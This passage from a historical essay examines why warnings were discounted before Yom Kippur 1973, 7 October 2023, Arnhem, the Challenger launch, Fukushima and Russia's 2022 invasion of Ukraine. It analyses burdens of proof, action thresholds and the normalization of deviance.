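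Adam Raz makes a more serious accusation in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*. He agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled Elazar, but argues that Dayan knew they were off. In Raz's view, Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first and the regular army to stop them on a new defensive line, so he did not need to know the exact hour of the attack. Dayan's conduct on the morning of the war is consistent with such a policy, but it is much weaker evidence that he knew about the devices. If he did know, his question to Zeira on Friday would have been odd.

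Other critics doubt that the devices would have helped. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, says they had no chance of adding anything to what Israel already had. Kipnis points out that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and used paper envelopes, delivered by hand, for the final order to switch from exercise to attack. But Uri Naaman, then a junior intelligence officer, recalls that once the devices were finally on, they confirmed preparations for a real war. Marwan had given his warning by then, so Naaman's account does not show what the devices would have picked up on Tuesday or Wednesday.

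If Shapira and Kipnis are right, Israel lost little information when Zeira refused to use the devices. But the leaders' faith in the devices becomes harder to defend, because it would have been misplaced even if he had switched them on. Egypt would have kept its plan off the lines, as Germany had kept its plan off the radio in 1944, so nine days of silence would have been hardly better evidence than nine hours that no attack was coming.

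### 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, crossed into Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, writing for KCSI, list some of the signs Israeli intelligence had collected. Hamas had rehearsed assaults on replicas of Israeli bases, flown drones near the border every day and placed men with explosives along it. Foreign governments had warned of "something big". Senior officers discounted these reports because they assumed Hamas did not want to provoke an Israeli counterattack.

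More than a year earlier, Israel had also obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an invasion, but officers judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported suspicious training.

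The army relied heavily on technology to guard the border. The barrier had cameras, radars, underground sensors and remotely controlled guns, which allowed the army to keep fewer soldiers nearby. Hamas used drones to disable cameras, guns and communications towers at the start of the attack. Commanders had also expected their intelligence services to detect preparations for a large invasion. In the hours before the attack, officers noticed unusual signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but found harmless explanations for them. Other indications suggested a normal night.

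In February 2025 the army published the main findings of its own inquiries, which concluded that it had misjudged Hamas for years, believing the group was deterred and could mount only limited raids. The following week the internal security service, Shin Bet, acknowledged that it too had failed to give warning. In November 2025 a panel of former officers under the retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewing the army's work, criticised the failure to raise the alarm despite exceptionally good intelligence. These inquiries did not judge the political leaders, so they leave open the same question Oren raises about 1973. Much like the Agranat Commission, they found that the army had counted on receiving a warning and had no adequate plan for a surprise invasion on that scale.

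## Arnhem, Challenger and Fukushima: warnings against a decided course

In the Ardennes, the lack of a warning from Ultra reassured Allied commanders. Three months earlier, at Arnhem in the Netherlands, they had attacked despite a warning from Ultra. Taking that warning fully seriously would have meant giving up a plan they had already chosen.

People committed to a costly plan often demand more evidence against it than they demanded in its favour. Planners would normally have to show that a dangerous undertaking is safe enough before it begins. Commitment can reverse this burden of proof, so that the plan goes ahead unless those who warn against it can show that it is dangerous.

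The reversal matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. The operation stops if planners must show that it is at least 95% likely to avoid disaster, but goes ahead if critics must show that disaster is at least 95% likely, because neither side can meet its burden. The same evidence would lead to opposite decisions for any risk between 5% and 95%.

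An existing plan can justify a higher action threshold, because cancelling it means losing whatever it would have achieved. Money and effort already spent should not raise the threshold, since cancelling will not bring them back. How much would be lost by cancelling does not affect how likely the danger is, but planners who dread that loss may persuade themselves, without evidence, that a warning is false.

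### The panzer divisions at Arnhem

Operation Market Garden began on 17 September 1944. Airborne troops were to seize a series of Dutch bridges so that the British Second Army could cross the Rhine at Arnhem and advance into Germany. *Operation Market Garden at 80*, a page from Britain's National Collection of Aerial Photography, says commanders had only a week to prepare the operation, which sent about 35,000 troops by air. The British 1st Airborne Division landed near Arnhem, and the Germans effectively destroyed it.

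*Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), a research paper published by the Ministry of Defence, describes the first warnings, which came while Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery was planning a smaller version that would have used that division alone. On 5 September Ultra revealed an order sending parts of two armoured divisions, the 9th and 10th SS Panzer, to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A message decrypted the next day placed the 9th and its corps headquarters at Arnhem itself.

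Montgomery's head of intelligence, Edgar Williams, had good reasons for some doubt. The German retreat was so chaotic that units might not have carried out the order, and both divisions had lost most of their strength in France. Miles Dempsey, who commanded Second Army, was more worried and proposed crossing the Rhine further south, at Wesel. Montgomery insisted on Arnhem, and the British chiefs of staff supported him because they hoped to cut the supply routes to the launch sites of German V-2 rockets. But because of the warning, Montgomery and Dempsey agreed to add two American divisions, which would land further south.

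Over the next few days, the evidence improved, but the official assessments became more optimistic. Between 11 and 13 September, the Allies received Dutch reports that parts of the 9th SS Panzer Division had arrived at Arnhem. On the 14th, the Dutch resistance named specific places just north-east of the town. Yet an intelligence summary for 1st Airborne that day said a more optimistic estimate was now possible, arguing that Germany was so short of men that every able-bodied soldier must already be fighting at the front.

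The optimism came largely from headquarters in Belgium. Anthony Tasker, the head of intelligence for the Allied airborne army, had visited on the 12th and found "no direct evidence" that the area held much more than anti-aircraft guns. Relying on this reversed the burden of proof. The planners were about to drop lightly armed troops nearly 70 miles behind the German front, so they needed good evidence that Arnhem was weakly defended, not just a lack of direct evidence that it had a strong garrison. There were reasons to expect one, since Arnhem had five barracks with room for about 5,000 men and was one of the last major river crossings before Germany. Bad weather had also stopped reconnaissance flights over the Netherlands on several days, so the Allies could have missed signs of a garrison.

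The Dutch reports alarmed Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters. His chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, proposed to Montgomery that a second division land at Arnhem, if necessary by cutting back the American landings further south. Bedell Smith recalled that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea".

### Major Urquhart's photographs

The best-known warning came from Major Brian Urquhart, the head of intelligence at the British Airborne Corps. In an interview for Cornelius Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far* (1974), he said he had shown his commander, Frederick Browning, low-level photographs of German tanks near Arnhem. Browning seemed uninterested and wondered aloud whether the tanks worked. Soon afterwards Urquhart's superiors relieved him of his duties, ostensibly on medical grounds. The film of the book made him the standard example of an officer punished for giving a correct warning.

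Ritchie's study corrects much of this story. The photograph appeared to be lost until 2014, when it turned up in a Dutch university's collection. Taken from a Spitfire at high altitude on 12 September, it shows tanks parked in a wood a few miles north of Arnhem. The tanks include Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns. Front-line units had stopped using Panzer IIIs by then, and nearly all their Panzer IVs had longer guns. Ritchie concludes that the tanks probably belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Göring division, not to the SS corps. Photographs taken later that day show that the tanks had gone. Some of them seem to have moved south to Son, where American paratroopers and Allied aircraft drove them off on the first day of the operation.

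Ritchie also doubts that any low-level flight took place. No record of one survives, and the squadron in question used low-level cameras only for fixed targets such as bridges. Urquhart told Ryan only that he had received the pictures, but later wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for the flight himself. A brigade major, Anthony Hibbert, also remembered Urquhart showing him pictures of tanks under trees, but Ritchie argues convincingly that both men were remembering enlargements of the high-altitude photograph.

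Browning had told senior officers of 1st Airborne about the SS corps on 7 September, so he did not conceal the danger either. But Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to capture the Arnhem bridge, said that later briefings never mentioned the corps again and that he had not considered it in his plan.

The photograph was therefore weaker evidence than the film suggests. An experienced officer might have guessed from the old tanks that they came from a training unit, but he could not have been sure. Ultra and the Dutch had already provided better evidence of the SS divisions, and Urquhart was right to worry about them. It is uncertain whether his superiors removed him for voicing that worry or because they thought he was ill.

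Other photographs, which probably deserved more attention, showed German troops escaping in landing craft and ferries across the Scheldt estuary, to the west. About 100,000 men got away in sixteen days, and at least three of their six divisions later fought against Market Garden. British intelligence officers acknowledged that some of these troops might appear, but Ritchie finds that this did not affect the plan.

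The Germans won mainly because they quickly assembled a large force of trainees, convalescents and garrison troops around the experienced SS men, not because a mass of tanks overwhelmed the landing. Hardly any tanks were near Arnhem on 17 September, and 1st Airborne had brought plenty of anti-tank guns. Montgomery later wrote of the SS corps, "We knew it was there", but admitted that he had been wrong to think it could not fight effectively. Even the officers who were more worried about the corps did not foresee how fast the Germans would react.

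### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* blamed the accident on the failure of a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had a primary rubber O-ring, and a secondary one behind it, to keep hot gas from escaping. The company Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

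On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest launch so far had been a year earlier, with the O-rings at an estimated 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it.

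At 8.45 that evening, the engineers telephoned NASA managers in Alabama and Florida with their worries. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. The managers asked for figures. Boisjoly could not quantify the risk and said only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much less gas had got through on that launch and that it was not as black.

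George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the secondary ring would seal the joint even if the primary one was slow. Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, said he could not recommend a launch, then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

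They talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the problem again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read their new recommendation over the telephone. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

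Lund's explanation to the inquiry is the best description of a reversed burden of proof in any of these cases. On earlier flights, Marshall had always made Thiokol show that the boosters were ready. This time, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the change only several days later. Nobody could prove that the O-rings would fail this time, because most had worked before. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, testified that the data were not conclusive but showed things "going in the wrong direction".

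Mulloy had a reasonable objection. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said a permanent limit of 53°F might prevent launches until April. But the decision that night was about a single launch, and in an earlier call Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy could have postponed that launch and argued about a permanent rule later.

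People lower down disbelieved the warning and failed to pass it on to those with the final say. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the question settled. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known of the warning.

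### The flights without damage

That night's argument about temperature came down to the two flights at 53°F and 75°F. Since hot gas had passed the seals on both, temperature seemed to make little difference. The Rogers Commission found that managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, whose temperatures were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights changes the picture. These are the commission's figures for the type of joint that failed:

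| Estimated O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results, but the pattern was still much too strong to ignore. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

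In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate Challenger's risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure. At 31°F, their figure for the launch temperature, they put the chance at 13% or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut the chance to about 2%. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight.

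On these figures, Challenger would probably have survived the launch, and the engineers would have looked overcautious. They would still have been right to recommend a delay, because it reduced the risk by 11 percentage points. That reduction was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for not plotting damage against temperature. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues, 2002) rejects this. The lecture version at the Online Ethics Center explains that the engineers had temperatures for only two of the flights. The 53°F figure was an estimate for the O-rings themselves, but the 75°F figure was the air temperature. Boisjoly had listed the data they needed months before. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but it is unfair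 to blame the engineers for not drawing a graph without the numbers. The lecture also objects that Tufte's graph showed erosion of the rings, when the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all.

Thompson had tested this by squeezing an O-ring between two metal plates and then moving the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens at launch. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the chance of the secondary ring sealing began to fall after less than a fifth of a second. Other tests were more reassuring. Boosters fired on the ground at between 47°F and 50°F had not leaked, and Mulloy cited two gas tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, but these tests were far from proving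 that a launch at 31°F would be safe.

### Normalization of deviance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers, at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something similar. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* (Hond, 2025) reports that the commission's findings had made her think of "amoral, calculating managers" who knowingly took risks. Her article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the general theory behind that view, which is that managers break rules when they expect the gain to outweigh any penalty.

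Vaughan's research changed her mind. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, argues that the supposed violations were in line with NASA's own rules. She called the underlying process the normalization of deviance, in which a group notices a problem its design did not allow for, decides it is tolerable and continues. After enough repetitions without disaster, the group no longer regards the problem as a warning.

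Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. The designers had expected the O-rings not to erode. When erosion appeared, engineers worked out how much a ring could lose and still seal. At one stage they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches and relied on tests showing that a ring could seal after losing 0.095, a margin of about 5%. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol reported that low temperature had made leaks more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". That July, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed closing the problem in the tracking system while his team was still trying to fix it. He told the commission he did this because he was asked to.

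The 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, that record would be consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. It also provided no direct evidence about a launch more than 20 degrees colder than any before it.

Normalization helps explain why the burden of proof fell on the engineers. By January 1986, flying with damaged O-rings was official policy, which Thiokol had helped to justify, so anyone who objected was asking for a change. The Online Ethics Center's lecture adds that after NASA decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign, the engineers saw no point in arguing that the shuttle was unsafe at every temperature. They could object only to conditions outside past experience, so they chose a limit of 53°F, which could look arbitrary to someone who did not know the history.

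Vaughan's theory does less to explain why Lund changed his mind within half an hour. Mason testified that the managers had discussed earlier tests in which O-rings sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. This may have reassured them, but Boisjoly and Thompson remained opposed, and no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason's remark about hats and the reaction from Marshall seem to explain the reversal better. Years of normalization had made the launch seem acceptable to NASA, and NASA's pressure as a customer then overcame Thiokol's last-minute objection.

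### Fukushima and the request for more study

Managers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had years rather than hours to consider a warning. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters reported that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that causes unusually large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had been recorded. The headquarters estimated the chance of one within thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

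The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), then assumed that a tsunami would reach 5.7 metres at most. The ground around the four oldest reactors was about 10 metres above the sea. In 2008, during a review of earthquake safety, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that the tsunami in the government's earthquake scenario could reach about 15.7 metres.

Engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. A barrier against such a wave might have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further, and the plant kept its existing defences. Makoto Takao, an engineer who had worked on the calculation, testified years later that he had expected to keep discussing countermeasures and that he felt the strength drain out of him at the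 decision.

TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent waves of about 14 or 15 metres over the site. They flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

Muto's doubts had some basis. The earthquake headquarters had rated the reliability of its own forecast C, on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster-prevention council had not used the forecast in its planning, and seismologists disagreed about it. TEPCO's calculation modelled the earthquake on one that had struck much further north in 1896. A responsible company could have wanted an expert review.

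But TEPCO could have taken precautions while the review went on. Suppose a barrier had cost 100 billion yen, more than the estimate Muto heard, and would have prevented losses of 13.3 trillion yen, the figure a Tokyo court later used. The action threshold for building it would have been about 0.75%, or 1.5% if it had only an even chance of working. A 6% chance over thirty years is about 2% over ten, which is above both thresholds. Watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would have cost much less.

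A modest precaution helped protect another company's plant. After a new tsunami forecast, Japan Atomic Power raised the wall around the seawater pumps at Tokai No. 2, further down the coast, from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. It flooded one pump through a gap that workers had not yet sealed, but the other pumps kept two of the three emergency generators running. The tsunami was far higher at Fukushima, so a wall of that size would not have saved TEPCO's plant.

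### What the inquiry and the courts decided

The Japanese parliament's independent commission published its report on the Fukushima accident in July 2012. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and said that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The commission found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It accused them of colluding to avoid rules that might interrupt the operation of existing reactors or help opponents in court.

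Japanese judges have since disagreed about whether the tsunami was foreseeable and whether anyone could have prevented the accident:

| Date | Court and case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Maebashi District Court, evacuees' suit | The tsunami was foreseeable; the state and TEPCO were both liable |
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Three former executives, including Muto, were not guilty |
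| June 2022 | Supreme Court, evacuees' suits | The state was not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit | Four former executives owed TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal case | The acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro became final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | The former executives owed nothing |

The third defendant in the criminal case, TEPCO's former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024, before the Supreme Court ruled. The shareholders appealed against the 2025 judgment.

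Some of the disagreement reflects different legal questions. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim. In 2022 the Supreme Court held, by three to one, that a wall designed for the predicted wave would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger overall and came over the eastern side of the site as well as the south. The court did not decide whether officials should have foreseen the tsunami. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought that the regulator should also have required watertight buildings, which could have prevented the accident.

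The rulings on the executives also depended on which precaution the judges considered. The criminal court concluded in 2019 that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to require the executives to shut the reactors down, and the Tokyo High Court reasoned in much the same way in 2025. The district court in the shareholders' case considered a much cheaper measure, making the buildings watertight, and found the forecast reliable enough to require it. These judgments are less contradictory than they look, because shutting down a power station has a much higher action threshold than fitting watertight doors. The High Court and the district court still disagreed about how much weight the forecast deserved.

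### The strength of the evidence and the cost of heeding it

The decision to launch Challenger is the hardest to defend. The engineers' evidence was incomplete, but they had a plausible mechanism, an experiment that supported it and problems on the coldest previous flight. A postponement would have lasted hours or days. Even if Mulloy was right that a permanent temperature limit could have delayed NASA by months, the managers did not have to decide on one that evening.

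At Arnhem the evidence was stronger in one respect, since Ultra and the Dutch resistance independently and correctly reported the SS divisions. But no source could show how quickly the Germans would organise a defence. Cancelling the operation would also have been a much greater sacrifice than delaying a shuttle, because Montgomery saw it as a chance to end the war in 1944. A reasonable commander might have accepted a considerable risk for that. Even Bedell Smith's more modest proposal, to move a division to Arnhem, would have weakened the landings meant to open the road there. Montgomery is more open to criticism for dismissing the proposal so lightly than for rejecting it.

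The Fukushima forecast implied only about a 0.2% chance of the earthquake in any one year, so nobody could have called disaster imminent in 2008. That was a good argument against shutting the plant immediately, but not against precautions that would have protected it for decades. Muto's request for more study sounded neutral, but while the reactors ran behind the old defences, it had the same practical effect as rejecting the warning.

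## Ukraine in 2022 and accepting the facts but not the conclusion

TEPCO's managers doubted a forecast about an earthquake that nobody had observed, but Russia's military buildup around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22 was visible in commercial satellite photographs. Nearly every government accepted that the troops were there. Many still did not believe that President Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion, which he did on 24 February 2022.

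The recipient of a warning can accept the sender's facts but disagree about what they mean. Stalin had also accepted that an army was at his border, but he suspected that many of the reports about it were meant to deceive him. In 2022 the disagreement was mainly about what Putin intended and how much he would risk.

### From the first briefing to the invasion

In *Out of the Shadows*, Jones (2026) reconstructs the American side from public sources, including long investigations by Politico, the Washington Post and the Guardian. Many of the witnesses are officials whose warning came true, and they may remember being more certain than they were.

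In mid-October 2021, President Biden's advisers showed him an assessment drawn from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. It predicted a winter attack from several directions. Two forces from the north would seize Kyiv, and Russian military intelligence would remove President Volodymyr Zelensky and install a friendly government. British intelligence agreed, but some officials in Biden's own administration thought Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine.

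At the end of October, Biden warned the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy of a possible invasion, but only the British prime minister found it plausible. In early November the CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow, spoke to Putin by telephone and came home believing Putin had already decided to attack. The White House was more cautious in public, and said in December that Putin had not yet made a decision.

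Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members in mid-November. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her evidence. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade, and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had gathered. The doubters wanted more proof. The United States and Britain gave them some, but the Americans held back much of the raw intelligence because a leak could have exposed their sources.

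Ukraine had the same difficulty. When its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed American officials for details in November, they offered none. They shared more as the attack approached. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, and fly troops in. Russian airborne troops landed there on the first day of the war. On 22 February Kuleba received intelligence about which Russian units would attack and what their targets were.

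Meanwhile, the United States was publishing some of what it knew:

| Date | What American officials disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives were in place to stage a fake Ukrainian attack |
| 20 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to run an occupation government |
| 28 January | Russia was stockpiling blood and building field hospitals |
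| 3 February | Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity |
| 11 February | An invasion could begin any day |

On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and might move on Kyiv, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. Four days later the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, telephoned Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, to say that the attack would come that weekend. "We did not believe that the war was coming," Borrell admitted months later, in a speech that Eckel quotes in *How Did Everybody Get The Ukraine Invasion Predictions So Wrong?*

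### French and German doubts

German officials largely ignored a Russian build-up in April 2021 but took the second one seriously. "You never pull that number of troops together without intentions," one senior official told Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (*A Friendship Betrayed*, 2025). The official's colleagues thought the intention was to pressure Ukraine. Putin looked as if he was going to attack, the official recalled, "but he has to be crazy to do it."

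Germany also had an economic reason to hope Russia would not invade. It was buying more than half of its natural gas from Russia, and its industry lobbied hard to protect the trade. Sweijs and colleagues think this may have encouraged officials to dismiss the possibility of a full invasion, though they cannot tell from their interviews how much it mattered.

Accounts differ on what the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, told the government. Robert Habeck, then vice-chancellor, said that it had called the build-up an exercise and predicted that the worst would not happen, according to Brussels Signal's *Minister slams own intelligence services for failing to predict invasion of Ukraine* (2023). The BND's head, Bruno Kahl, maintains that his service was confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks beforehand. Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard*, notes that on 16 February the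 BND told a parliamentary committee that Russia could attack at any time but had not yet given the order. This may have been true, but it gave little reassurance, because an army already in position can attack within hours of an order.

Kahl's conduct is hard to reconcile with his account. He reportedly told Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen. He arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February and had to escape by road, which took about 40 hours. He has since said he knew the trip was dangerous.

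French military intelligence had followed the Russian build-up closely and considered an invasion possible. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, said afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The services changed their minds only on the evening before the attack, because of intelligence from allies.

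### What Zelensky believed

Zelensky told the Americans in November that their information was not specific enough. He also thought that if the danger were so urgent, they would already have been sending Ukraine more advanced weapons. He was sensible to judge how seriously the Americans took their own warning by what they did, but the United States had other reasons for restraint, including fear of being drawn into a war with Russia.

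Zelensky also feared panic. In January he asked Biden to tone down the public warnings, which he said were frightening the markets. He later said that if he had sown chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and the Russians would have "devoured" Ukraine. He also worried that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was the aggressor.

Zelensky therefore had good reason to sound calmer than he was, and he may have believed the warnings more than he admitted. But when Biden told him in private that Kyiv was a likely target, he reportedly still denied that Russia would invade. He had little need to say this to Biden if he was only trying to prevent panic. An adviser has also said that Zelensky thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

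He probably accepted that some attack was a serious risk, but not that Russia would march on the capital. Many Ukrainian officers likewise expected the main attack in the east, where they had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. The head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, was more worried, and had said publicly in November that Russia was preparing to invade in January or February and that his timing was almost the same as the Americans'. Yet three days before the invasion, the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, was still saying that an attack was not imminent, according to War on the Rocks.

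Ukraine's public doubts also affected other governments. Jones reports that NATO sceptics pointed out that even the Ukrainians were unconvinced. If Ukrainian leaders were partly trying to calm their own public, their statements were weaker evidence than the allies supposed.

### Analysts who were right about the cost

Most outside experts also thought a full invasion unlikely. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed forecasts made from late 2021 until the attack, mainly in English but including some by Russians. Many forecasters reasoned that Putin would hold back because a long occupation, severe sanctions and perhaps unrest at home would outweigh the benefits of invading.

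They were right that the war would be extremely costly for Russia, and Putin had access to plenty of information suggesting the same. According to Driedger and Polianskii, they underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks, which had grown with each military operation since Georgia in 2008, and his overconfidence, which came partly from officials increasingly telling him what they thought he wanted to hear. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had thought an invasion unlikely, and note that there was little evidence of either tendency before February 2022.

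The forecasters mistakenly assumed that Putin knew how damaging an invasion would be for Russia. Suppose they were certain that a well-informed Putin would not attack, but saw a 20% chance that he had badly misjudged the war and an 80% chance that he would attack if he had. The chance of an invasion would then be 16%, which is low but still high enough to justify many precautions.

Some of the best-informed doubters made the same mistake. On 24 January 2022 a group of Ukrainian military experts called an attempt to capture most of the country "an adventure with no chance of success", according to The Moscow Times' *The world missed the warning of 2014 Ukraine invasion* (2025). The first invasion force did fail, but the experts' argument showed only that Putin would be unwise to send it, not that he wouldn't send it.

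*Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that Putin's decision was a risky but rational gamble given what he knew at the time. Driedger and Polianskii would reply that better information was available to him. The dispute hardly matters to a forecaster, because a leader can act logically on a false belief, and the forecaster has to allow for that belief.

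Many well-placed Russians were surprised too. Ivan Timofeev, who runs a Russian foreign-policy think tank, had thought the costs made war unlikely. In The Moscow Times' *Why experts believed an armed conflict with Ukraine would never happen* (2022), he wrote that experts in Russia and abroad had laughed off the warnings as propaganda. Western officials said that even some of Putin's security advisers were startled to learn what he had been telling foreign leaders.

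American analysts were puzzled to find that Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and that many of the troops did not know why they were there. A foreign intelligence service with honest informants among those commanders could have heard sincere denials that an attack was planned. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the warnings "hysteria", but his denials were much weaker evidence because he would have said the same whether or not an attack was coming.

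People could reach the right conclusion without secret intelligence. Michaels studied public statements by selected researchers at German universities and think tanks between 1 November and 23 February, and found a steady flow of timely, accurate warnings. Experts Michaels interviewed said the government had shown little interest in discussing a full-scale attack.

### Distrust after Iraq

In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, presented the United Nations Security Council with intelligence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the next month and found no stockpiles. When Blinken addressed the Council on 17 February 2022, he acknowledged that people remembered "previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out".

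According to Sweijs and colleagues, German officials trusted American intelligence less because they remembered the mistake over Iraq. One German official told Michaels they had discounted the American and British disclosures because the sources were unknown. This was a reasonable response to an unexplained claim from a government that had recently been badly wrong.

An invented example separates distrust of the source from a different view of Putin. Suppose the secret intelligence is 20 times as likely to appear if Russia is going to invade as if it is bluffing. Someone who half-remembers Iraq might treat it as only 5 times as likely. Bayes' rule then gives these chances of an invasion:

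| View of Putin before the intelligence | Recipient trusts the source | Recipient partly distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that he would invade | 90% | 68% |
| 2% chance that he would invade | 29% | 9% |

In this example, a sceptic who put the chance of an invasion at 9% would still think it unlikely after coming to trust the source completely. The same sceptic would expect an invasion after adopting the more pessimistic view of Putin, even while still doubting the source.

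The real disagreement seems to have followed a similar pattern. The doubters inside Biden's administration were part of the government that had collected the intelligence, so distrust of a foreign service cannot explain their view. Britain had made the same mistake about Iraq but believed the warning in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also believed it, although they had publicly endorsed Powell's evidence in 2003 and had at least as much reason as Germany to feel misled. They had been under Soviet rule until 1991 and had long regarded Russia as a threat.

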